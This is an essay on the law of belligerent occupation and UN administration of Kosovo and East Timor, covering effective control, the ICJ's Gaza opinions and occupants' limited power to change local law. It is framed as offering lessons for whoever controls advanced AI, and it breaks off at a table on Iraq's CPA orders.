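# Governing Without Consent: The Law of Occupation, UN Territorial Administration, and Their Lessons for Those Who Control Advanced AI

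## Two kinds of rule without consent

In a belligerent occupation, a hostile army controls foreign territory and has displaced the local government's authority, but has not acquired title to the land. In international territorial administration, an international body governs a territory, either in place of local authorities or above them. Both put people under rulers they did not choose, and international law has detailed rules for each. The rules for occupying armies date from the late nineteenth century. The best-known cases of full government by the United Nations, Kosovo and East Timor, began in 1999.

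A company, government or group could gain decisive control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and claim to hold it for everyone, although most of the people affected never agreed to this. Occupation law and UN administration are worth comparing with this case because they are among the few developed attempts to bind rulers whose power comes from having actual control and whose subjects cannot vote them out.

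### Basic terms

The state whose forces hold the territory is the occupant, which the treaties call the Occupying Power. According to the international lawyer Kubo Mačák, an occupation begins when a territory falls under the effective control of foreign armed forces. Nobody has to declare one, and a state cannot escape the rules by denying that it is an occupant.

The displaced sovereign is the state or people entitled to the territory, whom the occupation keeps from governing it. Nineteenth-century lawyers had a government in mind, such as a king in exile. Self-determination, a people's right to decide its own political status, has widened the idea, because a people can hold that right without ever having had a state. In its *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024*, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, applied that right to the Palestinian territory that Israel has occupied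 since 1967. The court held, in an opinion that is authoritative but not binding, that under foreign occupation the right to self-determination is a peremptory norm, a rule that no state may set aside.

A protected person is a civilian in the hands of a warring party or occupant of which he or she is not a national. An occupant's own citizens who move into the territory are therefore not protected persons. Much of the 1949 law applies only to protected persons, so governments have disputed who qualifies. *Closing Loopholes Across Time* (2026), a legal essay on the site Just Security, describes two arguments that the United States made during its "global war on terror". The first was that a person had to be in occupied territory or in the home territory of a warring party, which would exclude civilians whom soldiers detain during an invasion, before any occupation has begun. The treaty's general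 definition has no such condition and covers people who find themselves in enemy hands "in any manner whatsoever". The second argument, which the United States pressed only for a time, was that people who fight without qualifying as prisoners of war have no protection under the Geneva Conventions at all.

Trusteeship means holding power for the benefit of others who do not direct its use. A guardian who runs an orphan's farm decides what to plant and when to sell, but the farm and its income belong to the child.

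### The bargain at Brussels and The Hague

Eighteenth-century jurists made little distinction between occupying a place and conquering it. The Swiss writer Emer de Vattel argued in 1758 that a conqueror should leave private owners their property, but assumed that the town itself passed to the conqueror. Georg Friedrich von Martens, a German jurist, wrote in 1789 that the victor had no duty to preserve the constitution of a conquered country, as Arai-Takahashi (2012) notes in *Preoccupied with occupation*, a history of the doctrine.

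The French Revolution introduced the idea that a country's territory belongs to its people, and the French constitution of 1791 renounced wars of conquest. Jurists took some decades to turn this idea into a doctrine about armies. Benvenisti (2008), in *The Origins of the Concept of Belligerent Occupation*, traces the doctrine to two steps. In 1844 August Wilhelm Heffter, a law professor in Berlin, argued that an invader who has not wholly defeated the enemy state only suspends the old government's authority and does not inherit it. Heffter still allowed an occupant that expected to keep the land when peace was made to govern much as a sovereign would. The Italian jurist Pasquale Fiore removed that allowance in 1865. He reasoned that if all nations hold equal title to their own territory, force cannot transfer the title, and whoever governs in the meantime must respect the nation's laws and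 both national and private property. This second step produced the conservation principle, the rule that an occupant leaves law and institutions as it found them unless it has a permitted reason to change them.

The Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 showed how unsettled the law of occupation was in practice. The Prussian authorities in Alsace announced that French law would stay in force, but their governor-general told the inhabitants that the occupation itself had removed them from French sovereignty. Each side accused the other of breaking the laws of war, and Russia called a conference at Brussels in 1874 to write them down. The Russian draft would have let an occupant maintain, modify or suspend existing laws according to the demands of war and the public interest. The delegates narrowed this, requiring the occupant to maintain the peacetime laws and change them only when necessary. Governments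 never ratified the Brussels text. Three years later Russia occupied Bulgaria, then under Ottoman rule, and quickly reorganised its administration. Fedor de Martens, the leading Russian international lawyer, argued that the overhaul was necessary because the Bulgarians had suffered for centuries under the old regime.

Smaller European states were unhappy with the Brussels wording, and Russia's reading of it cannot have reassured them. They got another chance at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where the delegates divided into likely occupants and likely victims of occupation. The second group saw signing any list of an occupant's powers as approving in advance what an invader might do to them, and the Belgian delegate proposed leaving most of the disputed points unsettled. De Martens, who chaired the session, persuaded this group that written limits would serve them better than none. They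 then won a tighter formula, under which an occupant must respect the laws in force "unless absolutely prevented". A second conference in 1907 repeated the rules on occupation almost word for word. They are now Articles 42 to 56 of the Hague Regulations, which are annexed to *Hague Convention IV* (1907).

Under these articles the occupant may govern. It must restore public order, and it may collect the existing taxes and requisition goods and services for its army. The ousted state keeps its title to the territory. The occupant cannot make the inhabitants swear allegiance, and it holds public land and buildings only as "administrator and usufructuary", someone who may take the yield of a property but must keep the capital intact for the owner. It must also respect the inhabitants' lives, family rights, religion and private property, and the articles ban pillage and collective penalties.

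A victorious state could no longer treat possession as ownership, and a defeated one had to accept that an enemy could lawfully tax and police its citizens. The people who would live under the arrangement had no delegation of their own. In Benvenisti's account, European states accepted the doctrine so quickly because governments wanted their citizens to be safe in enemy hands, but also feared that those citizens would use an occupation to secede or join the enemy. An occupant obliged to uphold the old laws would guard against both mistreatment and disloyalty. The same governments did not extend the arrangement to colonised peoples.

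### The Fourth Geneva Convention and the 2025 Commentary

The Hague Regulations cover the treatment of civilians in only a few short articles, which proved inadequate in the First World War. A Red Cross conference in Tokyo backed a draft treaty on enemy civilians in 1934, and Switzerland called a diplomatic conference for early 1940 to negotiate it, but the Second World War began first. States finally adopted the Fourth Geneva Convention on 12 August 1949. It supplements the Hague Regulations, so an occupant has to comply with both. The International Court of Justice has confirmed that the Regulations are now customary law, so they bind even states that never signed them.

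The new treaty has 159 articles. Most of its additions concern people, whereas the Hague text had been at least as concerned with governments. An occupant must treat protected persons humanely at all times. It may not torture them, take them hostage or punish them collectively. It may not deport them from the territory or move its own civilians in. It has duties over food, medical supplies, schools and hospitals, and a long section regulates internment, the detention of civilians on security grounds without a criminal charge. The treaty also expressly authorizes occupants to take measures of control and security, including internment.

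Many of these articles leave room for argument, so lawyers rely on commentaries. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation based in Geneva, published its original commentary on the Fourth Convention in 1958 and an updated one in October 2025, after five years of research and consultation. According to the ICRC's *Protecting civilians in good faith*, the updated Commentary explains the Convention article by article for military lawyers, officials, judges and academics. It draws on more than 75 years of state practice, court decisions and field experience, and acknowledges diverging views. The Commentary is not law, so a state does not break the law merely by disagreeing with it. Its influence depends on whether courts and military legal advisers accept its readings.

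Jean-Marie Henckaerts, who heads the project, argues that the readings rest on the general law of treaties and not only on humanitarian preference. That law requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith and in light of its purpose, which here is to protect people. A government that stretches a phrase such as "without undue delay" until the protection means nothing is therefore misapplying the Convention, however literal its reading. The essay on Just Security presents the update as a response to decades of states reading the exceptions broadly. On the disputed detainees, for instance, the Commentary opposes the geographical condition that the US Defense Department has written into its Law of War Manual. Some ambiguity remains, according to the essay, because the Commentary also says that certain parts of the Convention apply only in occupied territory or in the territory of a warring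 party.

### Government by the United Nations

UN administration starts with a decision of the Security Council, the fifteen-member body whose resolutions can bind every UN member. On 10 June 1999, at the end of NATO's bombing campaign against Yugoslavia, the Council adopted Resolution 1244, which put Kosovo under UN civil administration but left it formally part of Yugoslavia. On 25 October 1999, Resolution 1272 gave the UN full charge of East Timor, a former Portuguese colony that Indonesia had invaded in 1975. Pro-Indonesian militias had just devastated the territory after its people voted to separate. In both places, the head of the UN mission, called the Special Representative, held legislative and executive power. East Timor became independent on 20 May 2002. Resolution 1244 set no end date for the administration of Kosovo, and states still disagree about Kosovo's status, although its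 leaders declared independence in 2008.

### Whose consent is missing

"Without consent" can refer to three different parties: the state whose territory is governed, the people who live there, and the Security Council. If a government freely invites foreign troops in, they are not a hostile army, and the law of occupation normally does not apply. The people may disagree with the state that claims to act for them. The Security Council can make foreign rule lawful by authorising it, even if the state objects, but this authorisation comes from outside and does not show that anyone in the territory wants to live under the ruler.

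| | Ousted state or previous ruler | People of the territory | Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belligerent occupation | Missing | Missing | Not a condition for the rules to apply |
| Kosovo, from 1999 | Yugoslavia accepted, after eleven weeks of bombing | No vote on UN rule | Given |
| East Timor, 1999–2002 | Indonesia and Portugal agreed in advance to a UN transition if voters rejected autonomy within Indonesia | Voted to separate from Indonesia, with no separate vote on the UN's powers | Given |

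An ordinary occupation lacks the first two, and whether it has the third does not determine what the occupant owes the inhabitants. The International Court of Justice found nothing in the Convention or in customary law that makes an occupant's powers and duties depend on how the occupation began. An army that crossed the border in self-defence therefore owes the inhabitants the same things as an aggressor. Whether either may stay is a separate question that depends on the ban on acquiring territory by force and on self-determination.

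The UN missions had the Security Council's authority and, on paper, the agreement of the states concerned, though Yugoslavia's agreement is hard to call free. East Timor comes closest to popular consent, since 78.5 per cent of voters rejected autonomy within Indonesia in a ballot organised by the UN. They knew that a UN-run transition would follow, but nobody asked them whether one foreign official should hold all legislative and executive power, or for how long. Many Kosovo Albanians welcomed the UN's arrival, but welcoming it gave them no say in what the administration did next and no way to withdraw their support.

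### The occupant as trustee

Lawyers often call the occupant a trustee. *Illegal Occupation*, an article on Israel's rule over the Palestinian territory, sets out the reasons as basic tenets of the law of occupation. The occupied population, not the occupant, holds title to the territory. The occupant manages public order and civil life on trust for that population. Its control is temporary, so it may not be permanent or even indefinite. Arai-Takahashi uses a similar term, "temporary custodian".

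The ICJ's 2024 opinion supports much of this. The court held that an occupant has a duty to administer the territory for the benefit of the local population, that occupation cannot transfer title however long it lasts, and that the law merely tolerates the occupant's authority. It pointed to rules that make sense only on those assumptions, such as the requirements that an occupant in principle respect existing law and not alter the status of the territory's judges and officials.

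The law of occupation also serves the needs of the occupant's own army. Article 49 of the Regulations annexed to *Hague Convention IV* allows the occupant to levy extra money from the population for that army. Article 52 allows it to demand goods and services for the army, in proportion to the country's resources and against payment or a receipt. Article 53 allows it to take the ousted state's cash and any movable state property of military use. It may also seize privately owned vehicles and munitions, but must restore them and pay compensation at the peace. The convention's preamble aims to reduce the evils of war only "as far as military requirements permit". The 1949 treaty also gives the occupant powers of security and internment, and the ICJ described occupation as a response to military necessity in the same paragraph where it set out the duty to the local population.

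Ordinary trustees also recover their expenses from the estate, which partly answers the objection, since Article 49 covers the cost of administering the territory as well as the cost of the army. But a trustee's expenses come from running the trust, whereas an occupant can charge the beneficiaries for part of its army's upkeep while that army is still fighting their own state. It is also somewhat unclear who the beneficiary is. The Regulations describe the public land that an occupant must preserve as property "belonging to the hostile State", and the idea that the occupant holds it for the people owes much to the later growth of self-determination. The word "usufructuary", the nearest thing to "trustee" in the 1907 text, applies only to public real estate.

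The label is accurate in that an occupant may not keep the territory, treat its wealth as its own or stay for good. It is less accurate where the safety of the occupant's soldiers conflicts with the welfare of the inhabitants, because the law then allows the occupant, within limits, to put its soldiers first.

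## Deciding whether a territory is occupied

An occupant's duties begin only when an occupation does, so a government that wants to avoid them will often deny that it is occupying anything. Under Article 42 of the Hague Regulations, a territory is occupied when it is in fact under the authority of a hostile army. The occupation extends only to places where that authority "has been established and can be exercised". The Fourth Geneva Convention doesn't define occupation, but it applies even to occupations that meet no armed resistance, as the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia points out in its guide *Occupation and IHL*. An occupation may cover a small part of a country and need not last long.

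Lawyers summarise the test as "effective control", a phrase that appears in no treaty. Ferraro (2012), in *Determining the beginning and end of an occupation under international humanitarian law*, traces the idea to the Brussels conference of 1874, where delegates compared occupation to naval blockade. States did not recognise a blockade that existed only on paper, and nearly all the delegates thought an occupation should likewise exist only where the army could control the ground.

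### Three conditions

Ferraro divides effective control into three conditions that must all hold: foreign forces are present without consent, the local government cannot exercise its authority, and the foreign forces can exercise authority in its place.

No fixed number of troops makes an army "present". The US Army's field manual says that the number depends on the terrain, population density and the strength of resistance. Soldiers at a few strategic points are enough if they can reach the rest of the area within a reasonable time. Control of the air or the sea alone does not make an army present.

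Consent is harder to judge. At a 2008 ICRC meeting on when occupations begin and end, most of the experts thought that only genuine, valid and explicit consent keeps the law of occupation from applying. They were wary of "engineered consent", where an intervening state arranges the host's apparent agreement, and cited Panama and Czechoslovakia as examples. They would presume that a state with no working government has not consented. Consent can also be limited in scope. In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), Uganda argued that the Congolese president had invited its troops in. The court found that the invitation covered action against rebels near the eastern border, and that it would not have covered operations elsewhere even if it had remained in force.

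Security Council approval makes it harder still to decide whether a territory is occupied. One of the ICRC's experts argued that the law of occupation applied in Kosovo because NATO's bombing had extorted Yugoslavia's consent in 1999. Most of the others thought it very difficult to call a situation an occupation once the Council had endorsed the consent. According to *Military occupation*, an entry in the RULAC database of armed conflicts, a Council mandate does not settle the question by itself, because forces under a mandate may still be governing without the state's agreement. The Council can, however, declare parts of the law of occupation inapplicable.

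The second condition, that the local government can no longer function, separates occupation from invasion. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that battle areas are not occupied territory, but that sporadic local resistance, even when it succeeds, does not end an occupation. It followed the 1948 Hostages trial, in which an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried German generals over their conduct in south-eastern Europe. Siegrist (2011) recounts in *The Functional Beginning of Belligerent Occupation* that partisans had held parts of Greece and Yugoslavia at various times, but the American tribunal still treated both countries as occupied because the Germans could have taken physical control of any part whenever they wished.

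Local officials may remain in office during an occupation. Most of the ICRC's experts accepted that an occupant can share authority with them as long as it has the final say. If the two sides are still competing for the inhabitants' obedience, the territory is not yet occupied.

An army meets the third condition only if its presence in the area enables it to impose its authority there. Being stronger than its opponent is not enough, and neither is stopping the old government from working. One expert argued that an invader's duties should begin as soon as it deliberately stops the government from working, but several others objected that an army that removes a government and cannot replace it has created a vacuum, to which the law of occupation does not apply.

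### Authority exercised or merely available

The International Court of Justice's judgment on the Congo implies that a district may not be occupied if an army could govern it but chooses not to. The court wanted evidence that Ugandan forces "had substituted their own authority for that of the Congolese Government", and it found such evidence only in Ituri, a district in the north-east. General Kazini, the Ugandan commander, had created a new province there in June 1999, appointed its governor and made suggestions on how to run it. Uganda admitted to having "administrative control" at Kisangani Airport, but the court found nothing in the case file to justify calling the troops' presence there an occupation. It also rejected the claim that Uganda had occupied the areas run by Congolese rebel movements, because the evidence did not show that Uganda controlled those movements.

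The finding mattered because an occupant has to protect the inhabitants from other people as well as from its own soldiers. Uganda was therefore responsible in Ituri for any lack of vigilance in preventing abuses by others, but it had no such duty as an occupant at the airport.

The ICRC's experts unanimously rejected the court's test as too narrow. Most of them thought the ability to exert authority was enough. Their best example was Denmark in the Second World War, where German forces had military supremacy but let the Danish government keep governing. They argued that, under the court's test, Germany would not have occupied Denmark.

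The two tests give opposite incentives to a commander who would rather not govern. If he becomes an occupant only by exercising authority, he can appoint nobody, issue no orders, leave the police stations empty and deny that he is one. The inhabitants have then lost their own government and have no claim on the army that removed it. If the ability to govern is enough, he is already an occupant, and he breaches his duties by failing to keep order. Installing a puppet government to act for him does not release him from those duties.

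The court's test does have the advantage of relying on actual events. One of the experts worried that a test of ability would be abstract and uncertain, and wanted proof that the army was exerting at least some authority. Another replied that a judge could look for evidence that the army lacked the ability, such as successful challenges to its overall authority. In Kisangani, for example, Ugandan troops fought large battles against Rwandan forces in 1999 and 2000, so Uganda probably could not have imposed its will on the city even if it had tried. A test of ability would therefore not necessarily have changed the result.

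Article 42 fits neither position perfectly. The words "can be exercised" support the experts, and the court's phrase "established and exercised" omits the "can". But the article also says that authority must have "been established", so it is not enough for an army to have a capacity it has never used to displace anyone. The experts' reading is better as long as the army has first entered and put the local government at its mercy. The court did not require a structured military administration, so its test is also less demanding than it may sound. Its main evidence that Ituri was occupied was one general's decision to create a province and name its governor.

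### Title, motive and the lawfulness of the war

The test is factual, so an occupant's reasons for being there do not affect the answer. In the Hostages judgment, the Nuremberg tribunal said that "whether the invasion was lawful or criminal is not an important factor" in deciding what an occupant and the inhabitants owe each other. Dinstein, in *The International Law of Belligerent Occupation*, cites a Dutch court that took the same view that year in the trial of Christiansen. Uganda told the International Court of Justice that it had acted in self-defence, and the court replied that no justification for the occupation would be relevant. It also did not matter whether General Kazini had disobeyed orders when he created his province.

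The drawback of this neutrality is that even an aggressor gains powers of taxation, requisition and internment. But civilians would be worse off if the duties depended on who started the war. Warring states seldom agree on that, and each side could claim to be exempt until somebody settled the question.

Claiming to own the land does not help the occupant either. A state cannot occupy its own territory, but a claim alone does not make territory its own. Israel regards East Jerusalem as part of Israel, while the International Court of Justice considers it to have been occupied since 1967. In October 2024 Israel's parliament banned UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, from operating in Israel's "sovereign territory". Israel applied the law to East Jerusalem, and the agency had to leave its compound there. According to the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court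 of Justice* (2025), UN agencies need Israel's consent to work on Israeli territory, but Israel may not decide the matter alone in the same way in occupied territory.

States seldom call themselves occupants. The ICRC's report on the expert meetings gives two reasons: occupation has a bad name, and the law would limit powers that the state would prefer to use as it likes. Iraq in 2003 was unusual because a Security Council resolution referred to the "occupying powers" there as a matter of course. A state can still gain time by refusing the label. Uganda's troops reached Kisangani Airport in September 1998 and had left the Congo by June 2003, but it was December 2005 before the court decided which areas they had occupied.

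### Gaza after 2005

Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers from the Gaza Strip in 2005 and has since maintained that it no longer occupies the territory. The Atlantic Council's *Israel claims it is no longer occupying the Gaza Strip* compares this claim with the court's 2024 opinion. UN investigators found that Israel still controlled Gaza's airspace and territorial waters and regulated the crossings, including much of what happened at the one Egypt ran. Israel also enforced a no-go zone inside the boundary fence and controlled the population register, so Palestinians could not obtain or change an identity card without its approval.

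On the usual view, the occupation should have ended when the troops left. Most of the ICRC's experts held that an occupation can neither begin nor continue without soldiers on the ground. Ferraro argues that an army cannot keep order, run hospitals or administer public land from outside, so it makes little sense to impose those duties on it. He also argues that if the power to invade were enough for occupation, every strong state would be occupying its weaker neighbours. He did wonder whether an exception might be needed where an army leaves but keeps key elements of its authority.

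In 2024 the International Court of Justice adopted something close to that exception. It held that a state that has established control can keep it without troops in place if it can make its physical presence felt "within a reasonable time". After a withdrawal, the state still has duties to the extent that it "remains capable of exercising, and continues to exercise" parts of its authority in place of the local government. The Court therefore found that Israel's withdrawal from Gaza had not entirely released it from its duties, which remained "commensurate with the degree of its effective control".

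The wording combines the two sides of the earlier dispute. A former occupant keeps its duties only if it can exercise authority and is still exercising some of it. Once the army has given up every function of government, the ability to return is not enough to preserve those duties.

In October 2025 the court applied the same scale and found that Israel's duties had grown significantly since 7 October 2023 because its control had grown significantly. It pointed to Israel's military hold on large parts of Gaza and its blocking of all aid between 2 March and 18 May 2025. Continued fighting did not suspend these duties, although its intensity could affect what Israel had to do to fulfil some of them.

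Lawyers call this the functional approach. Pearce, in *A Binary in Crisis*, presents it as a way to avoid two unattractive results. If Gaza had remained fully occupied after 2005, Israel would have had to enforce law and order in a place where it had no police or soldiers. If the occupation had ended completely, the law of occupation would not have applied to Israel's control of the crossings.

The objection is that nobody can tell in advance what a "commensurate" duty is. *Filling in the Blanks* (2025), an essay on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, asks which elements of authority count, and whether every duty can shrink in proportion or only some. Officials at a border crossing need to know their duties before a court rules on them, and a state with good lawyers can dispute its share of each duty. The essay also notes that one of the court's judges, Gómez Robledo, criticised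 it in 2025 for not explicitly declaring that Gaza was under full occupation.

If the line is clear, however, a state knows exactly how to avoid its duties. It can withdraw its last soldier, keep the powers it finds useful and leave the local authorities to deal with the consequences. The line has also never been very clear. Ferraro observes that it has been extremely difficult to date the start of the occupation of Iraq in 2003, even with coalition troops all over the country.

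Siegrist's distinction between prohibitions and duties to provide makes the graduated approach easier to apply. He was asking which rules an invading army could obey before it had full control. It can comply with prohibitions from the start, because refraining from something requires no administrative machinery. Duties to provide something require more control, but many already include a limit, such as "as far as possible" or "to the fullest extent of the means available". By the same reasoning, when an army withdraws, the prohibitions still apply in full, while the duties to provide shrink with the means it has kept. Some uncertainty remains, but most of it concerns the duties to provide.

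### A withdrawal that keeps the borders

Suppose an army has governed a foreign province for ten years. It then withdraws all its troops to bases an hour's drive away and hands the police, courts and schools to a local council. It still controls the border crossings and airspace, and it runs the population register, so nobody can get an identity card without its approval. The council has never agreed to any of this.

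There is no consent, but the troops have left the province. Most of the ICRC's experts would consider the occupation over. They disagreed about what obligations the army would still have. Some would apply the law of occupation to whatever authority it had kept, and others would apply other rules, such as human rights law.

Under the court's 2024 opinion, the army is still bound by the law of occupation to the extent that it still exercises authority there. It established its authority long ago and could return within an hour. The council governs in most respects, but it cannot admit a shipment of medicine or give a newborn child valid papers, because the army decides those things.

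The court did not list the duties that come with each retained power, but some follow fairly easily. The army controls the crossings, so it has to let food and medical supplies through. It also runs the register, so it has to keep registering births and may not withhold papers as a collective punishment. It does not have to investigate burglaries, which are now the council's responsibility. A hospital is a less obvious case. The council runs it and is responsible for a shortage of nurses, but the army is responsible if the generators stop because it is holding fuel at the border.

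If the army then closes every crossing and sends troops back into half the province, its duties grow again and may include keeping public order in the half it holds. A neighbouring state with an equally strong air force, which could seize the province tomorrow but has never entered it, has no duties to the inhabitants as an occupant.

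## Changing local law and the permitted reasons for it

When an army occupies a district, the courts, tax offices and labour inspectors there already work under local law. Article 43 of the Hague Regulations and Article 64 of the Fourth Geneva Convention apply the conservation principle to that law and set out the exceptions. Sassòli (2005), in *Legislation and Maintenance of Public Order and Civil Life by Occupying Powers*, notes that occupants have misused Article 43, some by relying on its vagueness to legislate widely and others by citing their duty to respect local law as an excuse for neglecting the inhabitants' welfare.

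### Article 43 clause by clause

The article is a single sentence, which opens by stating that the authority of the legitimate power has "in fact" passed to the occupant. The occupant therefore gains the ability to govern without gaining title. After the First World War, Belgian courts took this so strictly that they refused to treat German decrees as law. Schwenk's *Legislative Power of the Military Occupant Under Article 43, Hague Regulations* describes a 1919 case about rent tribunals that the German governor-general had created. Belgium's highest court accepted that the tribunals' decisions bound the parties, but considered the decrees behind them mere commands of the enemy's army. Most authorities disagree with the Belgian view. The article lets an occupant depart from local law in some cases, and that exception would be pointless if the occupant could never legislate.

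The next clause requires the occupant to do everything in its power to restore and ensure what is usually translated as "public order and safety". Only the French text is authentic, and it reads "l'ordre et la vie publics". Baron Lambermont, the Belgian delegate at the Brussels conference of 1874, took "la vie publique" to mean the social functions and ordinary transactions of daily life. Many scholars and the Israeli Supreme Court therefore prefer "public order and civil life". Under this wider translation, the occupant has to help keep markets and payroll offices open, whereas an occupant responsible only for safety could post sentries and let them close. The wider duty also expands the occupant's powers, because it will more often have a reason to legislate.

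The words "as far as possible" make this a duty of effort, so an occupant must try properly but does not break the law if it fails. When looters stripped Iraqi hospitals and ministries in April 2003, some coalition soldiers reportedly said they had no orders to intervene. Sassòli considers the failure to intervene a breach of Article 43 if it was deliberate policy.

The last clause obliges the occupant to respect the laws in force "unless absolutely prevented". "Laws" includes the constitution, decrees, administrative regulations and court precedents. Read literally, the clause applies only when the occupant is acting to restore order and civil life, which would leave the occupant free to ignore local law when legislating for its own army. The clause is limited in this way because of how it was drafted. The Brussels text had dealt with public order and respect for local law in separate articles.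 When the delegates at The Hague could not agree in 1899 whether to keep the article on local law, the French delegate, Bihourd, proposed moving its substance into the article on public order. Motono, the Japanese delegate, objected at first that a general principle would lose its meaning there. Most lawyers have avoided this loss of meaning by reading the clause as a limit on all of an occupant's legislation.

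"Absolutely prevented" cannot be literal either, because an occupant can nearly always obey a local law if it accepts the consequences. Schwenk reads the phrase as "absolute necessity", since it replaced the word "necessity" in the Brussels text. Lawyers have disagreed about whose needs count. The US Army's rules of 1940 referred to military needs, and Zwanenburg (2004), in *Existentialism in Iraq*, thinks the Hague drafters had only those in mind. Schwenk argues that an occupant has to restore civil life mainly for the inhabitants' sake, so their needs must sometimes justify a change. Sassòli adds that the records of the Brussels conference do not equate "necessity" with military necessity. Most writers now accept both military and civilian needs as grounds for changing the law.

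### Article 64 and the wider exception

Under Article 64, the territory's penal laws stay in force, but the occupant may repeal or suspend any that threaten its security or prevent it from applying the Convention. A further paragraph allows the occupant to impose "provisions" of its own if they are essential for fulfilling its obligations under the Convention, maintaining orderly government, or protecting its forces, property and lines of communication.

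Some lawyers think these provisions can only be criminal laws, because the article belongs to a group of articles about criminal justice. During the 1949 negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted to limit the paragraph to penal provisions, and a drafting committee offered versions with and without the word "penal". The delegates chose the version without it by 20 votes to 8.

Sassòli also has another argument for the broad reading. Article 64 allows new provisions for orderly government but does not list orderly government among the reasons for repealing an old penal law. Read literally, the article would let an occupant make corrupt officials criminally liable if local law was silent, but not if local law expressly exempted them. The inhabitants would then have less protection where the old law was worse. Sassòli avoids this result by accepting that an essential new law may displace whatever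 contradicts it.

Under Article 43, an occupant had to show that something prevented it from respecting local law, whereas Article 64 lets it make a new law by showing that the law is essential to a permitted purpose. A legal duty, as well as a physical obstacle, can prevent an occupant from keeping a law. If the Convention requires it to protect a minority that a local statute persecutes, it has to set the statute aside. The main restraint is the word "essential", and the French text uses the stricter "indispensable". The ICRC's 1958 commentary called the resulting powers "very extensive and complex", but also warned occupants not to change laws merely to suit their own legal conceptions.

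### Reasons an occupant may give

Security is the least disputed reason for changing local law. An occupant can suspend conscription into the enemy's army and restrict weapons and public meetings. When American troops occupied part of the Rhineland in 1918, their orders also regulated alcohol, photographs and pigeons. But a security law cannot authorise anything the Convention forbids, such as collective punishment.

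An occupant may also legislate to carry out its treaty duties. The delegates in 1949 gave child welfare, labour, food, hygiene and public health as examples. Many lawyers would now add duties under human rights treaties.

Orderly government covers the running of state institutions. Several series of dinar notes were circulating in Iraq in 2003, and the occupying powers issued new ones. Sassòli accepts that issuing them could have been necessary to keep the economy working.

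The population's benefit is the broadest reason. Article 64 does not mention it separately, so lawyers derive it from the duty to ensure civil life. It can justify price controls, food rationing or calling up residents to fight fires. The case for such laws becomes stronger with time, because a society's rules need updating over the decades. Diakonia therefore includes the enhancement of civil life among the permitted reasons during prolonged occupations. However, this allows an occupant to gain more power to legislate by refusing to leave.

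An occupant may not change local law to serve its own economic or political interests. During the First World War, Germany split Belgium into two administrative districts and turned the University of Ghent into a Flemish institution. Separating Dutch and French speakers served Germany's political interests, and writers on occupation regularly cite these measures as unlawful.

The Israeli Supreme Court stated the exclusion most clearly in its *Jami'at Ascan* judgment of 1983. A Palestinian teachers' housing cooperative had challenged a plan to build West Bank roads across its land, arguing that the roads would serve Israel. Justice Aharon Barak held that a military commander may weigh only his army's security needs and the needs of the local population. He may not consider his own country's national, economic or social interests unless they affect one of those two. The court accepted the army's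 claim that the roads were for the inhabitants and ruled against the cooperative.

### Testing the motive

An occupant will seldom admit that it is legislating for its own benefit. In August 1918 the German authorities in Belgium voided all sales of vegetables still in the ground. Two years later the appeal court in Liège found that the decree was meant to bring down exorbitant prices, while the appeal court in Brussels found that it was meant to starve the population. Schwenk's account suggests that the decree's validity depended on which purpose a court accepted.

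The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein proposed a more objective test. When an occupant says that a law is for the inhabitants' good, one should ask whether the occupant has a similar law at home. A government that really believes in compulsory vaccination or workplace inspections will usually have introduced them for its own citizens. Dinstein later argued in *Legislation Under Article 43 of the Hague Regulations* (2004) that disputes about "orderly government" need such a test, above all in long occupations.

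The test works best against measures that an occupant would never impose on its own voters. It doesn't work against an occupant that exports its own legal system, since every law it brings has a counterpart at home. Sassòli rejects the test for this reason among others. He would have the occupant make only the changes its duties require and stay as close as possible to local legal, cultural and economic traditions. Suppose an American or British army occupies a country where judges lead criminal investigations, and the trials there are unfair. It may add the missing safeguards but may not introduce the adversarial trials used at home.

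An occupant can manipulate Sassòli's test through its choice of goal. A few amendments may be enough to provide a fair trial, but an occupant that says its goal is a modern justice system can present almost any reform as the minimum needed.

*Jami'at Ascan* suggests asking who benefits, but almost any project brings the inhabitants some benefit, and its use can change later. During the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, the army closed one of the planned roads, Route 443, to Palestinian vehicles while Israelis kept using it. The same court ruled the blanket ban unlawful in 2009, some 26 years after approving the roads as a service to the local population.

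An occupant can also create the need it uses to justify changing the law. When Israel introduced value added tax in 1976, it imposed the same tax in the West Bank and Gaza. Traders there argued that the Hague Regulations let an occupant collect existing taxes but not invent new ones. The Israeli Supreme Court upheld the tax in 1983, holding that even if the Regulations implied a general ban on new taxes, the need to maintain orderly government could justify an exception. Because goods moved freely between Israel and the territories, different tax rules would have required a barrier that hurt the local economy. This argument is reasonable once the markets have merged, but Israel's own policy had merged them. The tax also passes Dinstein's test automatically, because Israel had the same tax at home.

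A final question is whether a law suits a temporary ruler. In Dinstein's view, laws that an occupant makes out of necessity apply only while the occupation lasts. An occupant can comply in form only, by giving a law an expiry date and renewing it every year. A temporary law may also have permanent effects, for example if it allows somebody to buy a factory.

Israel applies its own law throughout East Jerusalem and, in many matters, to its settlers in the West Bank. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* (2024) puts the number of settlers at about 230,000 in East Jerusalem and 465,000 in the rest of the West Bank. According to Law for Palestine's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice*, the court found that none of the grounds in the second paragraph of Article 64 justified extending Israeli law in this way, so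 Israel had acted inconsistently with both Article 64 and Article 43. The court did not need to examine Israel's motives to reach this conclusion. It also counted the practice towards its finding of annexation. An occupant's own law can therefore pass Dinstein's test and still be unlawful in occupied territory, since a law the occupant has at home is not necessarily essential there.

### Three orders in Iraq

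The American-led Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) governed Iraq until 28 June 2004. Its first regulation gave it all the executive, legislative and judicial authority it needed to achieve its objectives, and the American diplomat Paul Bremer exercised that authority by signing numbered orders.

Order 1, of 16 May 2003, removed people in the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public jobs and barred them from future ones. It also removed all full party members from the top three layers of management in ministries, universities and hospitals. Order 39, of September 2003, let foreigners own Iraqi companies outright and take the profits abroad, except in the extraction of oil and other natural resources. Iraq's constitution had reserved such investment for citizens of Arab countries. Order 49, of February 2004, capped income tax at 15 per cent for people and companies.

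| | Order 1: de-Baathification | Order 39: foreign investment | Order 49: income tax |
|---|---|---|---|
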